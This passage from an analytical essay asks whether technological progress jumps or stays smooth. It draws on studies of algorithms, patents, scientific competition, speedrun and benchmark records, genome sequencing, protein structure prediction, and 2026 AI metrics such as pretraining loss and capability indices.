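Part of the contrast comes from what they counted as an improvement. A new algorithm qualified only if it lowered the rate at which the worst-case number of operations grows with the size of the problem. For a million items, going from about $n^2$ operations to about $n \log n$ makes a method roughly 50,000 times faster. Some steps that qualify are much smaller, such as going from $n^{2.9}$ to $n^{2.8}$, a fourfold gain at that size. But the data leave out many small steps, because making an existing method twice as fast doesn't change that growth rate.

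Even so, algorithms have something like a minimum workable performance. If a new method's work grows more slowly with the size of the problem than the old method's, it will be more than slightly better on a large enough problem, and how much better depends on the problem's size. For finding the nearest neighbour of a data point, the measured improvement ranges from 15-fold with a hundred items to about four million-fold with a hundred million.

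These figures ignore any fixed overhead that a new method adds. Sherry and Thompson were able to count the steps in full for 65 percent of the families, and the improvements were nearly the same size. One exception is the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying matrices, which, as far as they know, nobody has put into practice because its overhead is too large.

It is hard to say how many of these steps were jumps, because most families have too few improvements to show a past rate of progress. The first algorithm is also often a brute-force method, so a large improvement on it may have been easy. For example, the obvious way to build an optimal search tree takes exponential time. In 1971, Donald Knuth found a method that takes time proportional to $n^3$, and Hu and Tucker found an $n \log n$ method.

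Sherry and Thompson did not measure how many people had worked on each problem, so their study provides little evidence about neglect. They suggest that some of the families that did not improve had received little attention, while others were already as good as mathematics allows. But at least one textbook author thought every problem in the study important enough to discuss, so large steps also occur on problems that people care about.

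### Locating breaks with patents

Patents cite earlier patents, so researchers can use citations to trace how knowledge builds up in a field. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, tested five ways of finding patents that sent a field in a new direction. They built artificial citation networks and planted one such patent in each. The best method combined how much of a patent's knowledge survives in later patents with how many separate lines of earlier work the patent joins. It ranked the planted patent in the top three 96 to 99 percent of the time. It also gave high ranks to three real patents behind the spin-valve sensor, a well-known breakthrough in magnetic data storage.

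This method locates breaks in knowledge. It doesn't predict how fast a technology will improve or when its performance will jump. It also relies on later patents, so it can identify a break only after other inventors have built on it.

Park and Magee avoided defining a discontinuity by performance. They argued that no one had yet shown a statistically reliable discontinuity in performance, because the usual examples came from fast-improving fields where many data points could be missing. This objection is fair for sparse records, such as the heights of ancient structures, but much less convincing for the atomic bomb, whose gain was far too large for a few missing data points to explain.

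Their data also cast some doubt on Hanson's use of citations to measure how lumpy progress is. Among top-ranked patents in magnetic storage, slightly less knowledge tended to survive in the field from patents that were cited more often by later ones (a correlation of about −0.2). Any real link would be harder to see among leading patents alone, but the result suggests that citation counts may be a poor measure of how much an advance changed a technology.

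### Whether rivals make steps smaller

Competition could make steps smaller in a way the competitor model leaves out, because a scientist who fears losing a race may publish before the work is finished. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They used a public database that gives each structure objective quality scores, such as how fine a detail the measurements can resolve.

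Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure, using facts such as how many papers had already discussed it. In a sample of 20,434 newly solved structures, they compared proteins near the 90th percentile of estimated importance with those near the 10th. Two teams were in a close race for about 11 percent of the proteins near the 90th percentile and 7 percent of those near the 10th. Researchers finished the more promising structures more than two months sooner, and those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

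The link between a protein's promise and low quality changed little after adjusting for the protein's size and complexity, which suggests that the difficulty of the work explains little of it. Hill and Stein found a weaker link in publicly funded groups whose mission was to solve a wide variety of structures and who cared less about publishing first. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who believed their project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

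Later teams made up most of the lost quality, so competition seems to have split some careful advances into a rough first result and a later improvement. This is the best causal evidence that competition makes steps smaller, but the effect, two months less work, is far too small to turn a ten-year jump into a smooth trend. That figure does leave out the time researchers spent growing protein crystals, which is often the slowest part of the job. Hill and Stein also studied separate projects rather than a single record that successive teams tried to raise.

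Sood and colleagues likewise found smaller steps where there were more rivals, but also longer waits between steps. They counted rival technologies, such as LCD and plasma monitors, rather than rival firms. They estimate that an increase in rivals associated with 10 percent smaller steps is also associated with waits about 50 percent longer. One explanation they offer is that more technologies have to share the same money and researchers.

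The smaller steps support the idea that having few competitors leads to jumps. The longer waits conflict with one explanation for that idea, which is that someone in a crowded field soon takes any easy gain. Both studies could be right about the kind of competition they examined. Laboratories pursuing the same protein have a reason to hurry, while technologies that share a budget may slow one another down. A forecaster who counts competitors therefore needs to know whether they are pursuing the same result or sharing the same resources.

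### Long series of records

Speedrunners compete to finish a video game in the shortest time. Many aim at the same record, presumably with little money, so their records help separate the effects of competition from those of investment. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) collected 1,731 world records in 25 categories of popular games. They found that improvements shrank in a regular way as records accumulated, and estimated that the tenth improvement in a typical category was about 12 percent as large as the first.

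Only a few of the 25 categories had a clear trend break, in which slow progress suddenly became faster, and none seemed to have two. This suggests that a metric many people try to raise can improve fairly smoothly without big budgets. But Erdil and Sevilla included only categories with at least 50 records, which might exclude a category where a player found a trick that took the record close to its limit in one step. A larger sample of 53 categories gave similar results, but it had the same minimum.

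Erdil and Sevilla also tested a common model of progress against their data. In this model, every attempt is a random draw from the same distribution. If people make attempts at a constant rate, each wait for a new record should be about 2.7 times as long as the last, because a better record is harder to beat. The actual waits stayed roughly constant or grew slowly. So the simplest model of rivals making random draws doesn't fit these records, and neither does any version of the design model in which builders make the same number of attempts every year. Both models could fit if the number of attempts grew exponentially. Erdil and Sevilla found that explanation unconvincing, because someone who can freely choose the distribution and the rate of attempts can fit any series of records.

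Their second dataset contains 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, standard tests of AI systems. Improvements shrank more slowly here, and the tenth was typically about a quarter as large as the first. Forecasters can therefore use the number of earlier records as a predictor, because they know it in advance. This pattern somewhat supports the investment condition, because the first work on a problem seems to use up the easiest gains. However, the number of records is only a rough measure of the effort behind them.

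The sizes of improvements varied widely around this shrinking average. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that sudden large gains were unlikely but possible, and estimated that about one improvement in fifty would be ten times as large as recent ones. Whether such an improvement is a jump depends on how often the benchmark improves. If new records come twice a year, an improvement ten times the average size puts the benchmark only four and a half years ahead of the trend. A ten-year jump would require an improvement 21 times the average, and under their model fewer than one in a thousand would be that large.

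This estimate may be too low, because the model covers only ordinary variation around a trend. Erdil and Sevilla left out trend breaks because they had too few examples to test any explanation for them. The benchmark data also end in November 2021, so they omit the rapid gains AI systems have made since.

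## Contested metrics: those that stayed smooth and those that broke

If neglect, low spending or a lack of competitors causes jumps, a contested metric, meaning one that many well-funded groups are trying to raise, should rarely jump. AI Impacts looked for jumps in several famous trends that seem to fit this description and found none equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. But a smooth trend doesn't show that anyone was competing over it, so that needs separate evidence. Some of these fields had many rivals with little money, so their metrics weren't contested in this sense.

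### Trends that stayed smooth

The clearest case is the particle accelerator, which drives charged particles to high speeds so that physicists can study their collisions. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) uses data from a Livingston chart, the standard graph of record energies. It finds no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate in particle energy, the energy available in a collision, or the Lorentz factor, which measures how strongly relativity affects a moving particle.

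Governments paid for this race, and the record passed between their laboratories. Brookhaven in New York reached about 3 billion electronvolts in 1953, Berkeley reached 6 billion in 1954, and Dubna in the Soviet Union reached 10 billion in 1957. CERN, the European laboratory, reached 24 billion in November 1959, and Brookhaven regained the record in July 1960 with 33 billion. CERN's machine was less than a year ahead of the 1953 to 1957 trend. Both CERN's machine and Brookhaven's new one used strong focusing, a way of squeezing the beam that Brookhaven's physicists had published in 1952. If CERN had failed, Brookhaven would have set a similar record eight months later.

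Long-distance communication was also a rich and crowded field. In 1970 Corning, an American glassmaker, produced the first optical fibre clear enough for telephone traffic. Bell Labs was working on the same problem, as were a British industrial laboratory and Japan's telephone company.

Whether optical fibre brought a jump in bandwidth times distance depends on which trend it is compared with. AI Impacts found that fibre was 27 years ahead of an exponential trend. It found no jump of ten years or more against a double exponential, whose percentage growth rises over time and which fitted the data for 1840 to 2015 better.

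The 27-year figure also comes from a chart that left out minor improvements. The best coaxial cable of 1975 carried 274 megabits a second, with about 1 km between the repeaters that boost the signal. The first commercial fibre system carried 45 megabits a second, with 10 km between repeaters. Multiplying speed by distance gives 274 for the cable and 450 for the fibre, a gain of 64 percent. At the earlier rate of about 11 percent a year, that was roughly five years of progress, and subtracting the time between the two systems makes the jump smaller still. AI Impacts has warned since 2023 that its telecommunications study contains uncorrected errors, though it thinks they probably don't affect the conclusion.

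The capacity of transatlantic cables grew unusually fast from 1996 to 2001, when investors and new firms poured into telecommunications, but even this surge of money did not produce a jump. Capacity then stagnated for about 15 years. AI Impacts suspects that the investment bubble caused both the fast growth and the stagnation. A pause after a burst of spending fits the effort model.

The MOSFET transistor also arrived in a crowded market, with IBM, Sperry Rand and several other large companies already competing to sell computers. It left the growth of computations per dollar almost unchanged.

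In chess, the competitors were mostly small. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard hardware and rates them on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The largest departure from a straight line came in 2008 and was equivalent to four years of progress at the usual rate.

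Part of that departure came from a hardware change. The association moved some programs to a faster computer at about the time a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place. The average program on the list gained 120 points. The record rose more on the Swedish list than on other lists, which had not changed their hardware, and the 120-point gain roughly accounts for the difference.

Computer chess was certainly crowded, with programmers competing in yearly tournaments since 1970, but most of them worked alone or in small companies. The great exception was IBM, which built special hardware for Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. That spending hardly affects the Swedish ratings, which are based on standard computers. The smooth trend is therefore better evidence about software than about what a large budget can do.

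Image recognition is often cited as a field where progress broke sharply from its trend. ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs labelled photographs, began in 2010. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* mentions a similar contest that had run since 2005, so researchers were already competing, though mostly in universities. The best ImageNet program mislabelled 28.2 percent of the images in 2010 and about 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from a team of three in Toronto, mislabelled 16.4 percent, while every other team mislabelled at least 25 percent.

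AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend in raw error, four years ahead for the logarithm of the error, and six years ahead for its reciprocal. The earlier trend was only two years long, so none of these figures means much. A ten-year jump in raw error was impossible, because it would have required eleven years of progress at the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, or 26.4 points, and only 25.8 points of error remained.

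AlexNet's lead over its rivals was also far larger than a year's normal progress, and without AlexNet the record would barely have improved in 2012. A small team without a large budget found a large gain that a competitive field had missed. AlexNet therefore fits Yudkowsky's view better than the absence of a ten-year jump suggests.

### Genome sequencing

The cost of sequencing a human genome is probably the best-known break in a contested metric. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracks this cost at the sequencing centres it funds. Between September 2001 and October 2007 it fell from \$95 million to \$7.1 million, halving about every 1.6 years. The centres then switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once instead of about a hundred. The standard formula becomes

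$$\text{jump} = 1.6 \times \log_2\frac{\text{old cost}}{\text{new cost}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

Applied to the institute's figures, with October 2007 as the starting point, it gives these results:

| Date | Cost per genome | Years ahead of the 2001–2007 trend |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | \$7,150,000 | 0 |
| January 2008 | \$3,060,000 | 1.7 |
| October 2008 | \$343,000 | 6 |
| October 2009 | \$70,000 | 9 |
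| October 2011 | \$7,700 | 12 |
| May 2022 | \$525 | 8 |

The cost fell 21-fold in one year, but each of the four quarterly falls was less than two years ahead of the trend. This was a steep, temporary change in rate rather than a jump. Counting the whole new generation of machines as one advance would give a moderate jump, about 12 years ahead of the trend. But that lead took four years and many successive machines to build up, and part of it later disappeared.

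The field was crowded and well funded. Public laboratories and a private company, Celera, had raced to sequence the first human genome. The institute began funding work towards a \$1,000 genome in 2004, and in 2006 the X Prize Foundation offered \$10 million for fast, cheap sequencing. By the end of 2007, 454 Life Sciences, Illumina and Applied Biosystems were all selling the new kind of machine. The break came from a new mechanism, not from a single newcomer with a giant budget. A new mechanism also explains the break that came when aircraft took the contested speed record from ocean liners.

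The break was also visible in advance. The first of the new machines went on sale in 2005. In 2007, 454 sequenced James Watson's genome, reportedly for about \$1 million, while the institute's centres were still paying about \$9 million per genome. The sharp fall in 2008 therefore partly reflects when the centres switched to the new machines, and a graph of the lowest price anyone paid would have started to fall sooner.

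### Protein structure prediction

CASP is a blind test of protein structure prediction that has taken place every two years since 1994. Teams receive the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public and predict those shapes. Assessors score each prediction from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches the measured shape. For the hardest proteins, which resemble no known structure, the best team's median score stayed at roughly 30 to 40 from 2006 to 2016. AlphaFold, from the AI company DeepMind, scored about 58 at CASP13 in 2018. Its successor, AlphaFold 2, scored 87 at CASP14 in 2020.

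The size of the jump, measured in years ahead of the trend, depends almost entirely on which past rate is used. Suppose the record rose by ten points between 2006 and 2016, or one point a year. The gain of about 18 points in 2018 would then be 16 years ahead of the trend. The average rate from 2006 to 2018 would be about 2.3 points a year, so the further gain of 29 points in 2020 would be about 10 years ahead. If the forecaster used only the rate from 2016 to 2018, about 9 points a year, AlphaFold 2 would be about one year ahead.

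CASP scores therefore probably include at least one moderate jump, but the evidence is not very robust. The set of proteins changes each time, and some sets are harder than others. The earlier trend was also so flat and noisy that an error of a few points could greatly change the result. AlphaFold 2 was still a very large advance on any of these measures, since it gained most of the points still available.

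About a hundred groups took part in each round of CASP, so a shortage of competitors can't explain the jump. But most were academic groups, while DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company and could put many engineers on the problem full time. CASP was not fully contested, because the competitors were generally not well funded.

Money doesn't fully explain the result either. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks, which was modest by its standards. After DeepMind outlined its method, a University of Washington laboratory built a system, published in 2021, that came close to the same accuracy. Nearly matching AlphaFold 2 cost much less than developing it. DeepMind probably benefited from having the budget to try many designs, but the records don't show how much progress an academic team could have made with the same budget.

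Forecasters had some warning by 2020 because AlphaFold had clearly won the 2018 protein structure prediction contest. Before that, they could have noticed that neural networks were improving quickly in other fields and that a rich company was interested in proteins, but neither fact would have shown how well the networks would predict protein shapes.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) scores the model by the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The negative natural logarithm of this probability, averaged over the text, is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. A lower loss means better predictions.

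In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's losses on next-token prediction. Pachocki considers progress in this kind of prediction key to understanding advances in AI. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

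METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted one straight line to the years before February 2026 and another to the months after. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, which is 7.1 times as fast.

This is a change in rate. From February to November 2026, the second line falls by 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the earlier rate. After those nine months, the loss is about 4.6 years ahead of the old trend, a lead built up over several models. If the new rate continued, the loss would be ten years ahead by about October 2027, though no single model would have made a ten-year jump.

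The old trend was not very smooth. GPT-4, which OpenAI released about four months after GPT-3.5, reduced the loss by 0.08, equal to more than three and a half years of progress at 0.022 a year. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. So the first line averages a large fall and a long plateau, and the fall in 2026 ended the plateau.

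An ordinary backlog of work could explain this pattern. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished in about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used the computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but considers it the default explanation unless a better one is found.

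If gw is right, OpenAI partly neglected its pretraining loss, even though the field was extremely well funded. Raschka also says most attention had gone to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A forecaster who counted OpenAI's whole budget would have overestimated the effort going into lowering the loss. Christiano's argument has the same problem of where to draw the field's boundary.

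The next few models should help test this account. A backlog can run out, after which the loss should fall more slowly. If the loss keeps falling this fast for years, the cause is probably more lasting, such as AI systems helping to improve pretraining. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

The measurements also have problems. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a missing correction would make progress before 2026 look too slow and exaggerate the acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape was an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against the computing power used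 in training, which OpenAI's graph does not show.

### Capability indices and new benchmarks

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published a loss curve for the company on 4 December. He points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses any capability gained that way. That gain can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

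Progress on such an index can therefore stay steady while the loss breaks its trend. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 155.1 in December and 158.6 in March 2026. That is about 15 points a year in both periods. The last period is too short, and the scores too uncertain, to rule out a small change in pace.

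METR researchers suggest that the loss and the indices may differ because some models use extra output better than others. A model that gains a lot from writing at greater length could score higher on an index without having a lower loss. The suggestion comes from a note of 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The note presents it as a hypothesis, and METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

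The index's best score had already begun rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, according to nostalgebraist (2024) in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that has continued since. This was around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The change came from OpenAI's models, and progress in Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies made the same improvement at different times, whereas others attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with research.

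Some other measures of capability also sped up. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four metrics, where reasoning models brought a one-off gain and then two to three times faster progress. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress there may not have sped up because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, progress depended on which abilities developers worked to improve, even in a rich field.

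METR's time horizon measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizon once doubled about every seven months, and that with newer models it doubles about every three and a half months. At twice the old rate, the trend moves one more year ahead of the old forecast each year, so a ten-year lead would take ten years to build, although the effect on what AI can do would be large much sooner.

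Sometimes the same data fit either a rate change or a sudden gain. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform* and preferred a combination of the two. In this reading, a larger family of models called Mythos brought a substantial one-off gain, and progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. This is compatible with METR's earlier argument against a one-off gain alone. With so few models, a forecaster can't easily tell how much of the improvement will continue.

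Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast in 2026, but the benchmark is new and, unlike a long trend, has no earlier rate of progress from which to calculate a jump. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched this reasoning test in March, the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The low starting scores are partly a result of the design, because people build new benchmarks around tasks that current systems fail.

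The difference between 70.3 and 100 percent came partly from the adapted setup and partly from the model, much as some of the rise in chess ratings in 2008 came from new computers. A useful trend would need a series of models tested under the same conditions.

### Other explanations for smooth trends

Frequent measurement can make a trend look smoother. Someone who had only the October 2007 and October 2011 costs of sequencing a genome would calculate a jump of 12 years, yet the quarterly figures contain no jump. Competition and frequent measurement tend to occur together, because competitors usually want to compare their results often.

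An analyst can check for this by deleting most of the points and measuring the trend again. Chess ratings should pass, because they rose along nearly the same line for 34 years and were never more than about four years ahead of it. Genome sequencing fails, because its rate really changed.

The choice of scale matters just as much. Changing it turned fibre's 27-year jump into no jump and AlexNet's three-year lead into a six-year one. Elo ratings also make a sharp break in the chess trend harder to achieve than it might seem, because a program can beat its rivals easily and still fall short of a ten-year jump. The best programs gained about 2,100 points over 50 years, or about 42 points a year, so a ten-year jump would put a program about 420 points above the trend. By the Elo formula, it would score about 92 percent against an opponent on the trend line.

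AI indices have no natural scale either. Going from 140 to 150 on the Epoch index may not be the same improvement as going from 150 to 160, because the size of a point depends on the statistical model behind the index. Indices with overlapping benchmarks may also speed up together for the same artificial reason.

Hanson's averaging argument explains some smooth trends but not others. Grace wondered whether metrics that depend on fewer parts might jump more. For example, the energy in a fuel might jump more than the power of an engine, and engine power more than the speed of a car. Basic physical quantities have jumped only a modest number of times, which is some evidence against this idea.

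Averaging also smooths a metric only if the parts improve separately. If one change improves most of them at once, the metric can still move sharply. Pretraining loss averages over many tokens, but one improvement in training can make nearly all of them easier to predict. ImageNet scores average over many photographs, and AlexNet was better at labelling most kinds of object.

Developers may also smooth AI trends by fixing each model's most common failures first. Longer tasks expose rarer failures. If each new model removes a similar share of the remaining failures, the length of task it can finish should grow by a steady percentage. One company working at a constant pace could sustain such a trend for years, even without many rivals.

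Steady growth in spending is the hardest explanation to separate from competition, because rivals often push up one another's budgets. The transatlantic cables and OpenAI's loss suggest that steady spending matters, since both fields had strong competitors but progressed unevenly when investment or effort was uneven. If the number of competitors were enough to keep a trend smooth, neither should have changed pace so sharply.

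Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks at how spending interacts with new tools, using a model by Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research labour, whether human or AI, and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. If AI tools double the labour while computing power stays the same, progress is about 1.46 times as fast. If computing power doubles too, progress is twice as fast.

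METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers gave the company a reason to buy more computing power, and that counting the added computing power separately reduces AI's share to less than half. The rest of the acceleration would then come largely from spending on computing power, which a forecaster can track before any benchmark improves if the company discloses it.
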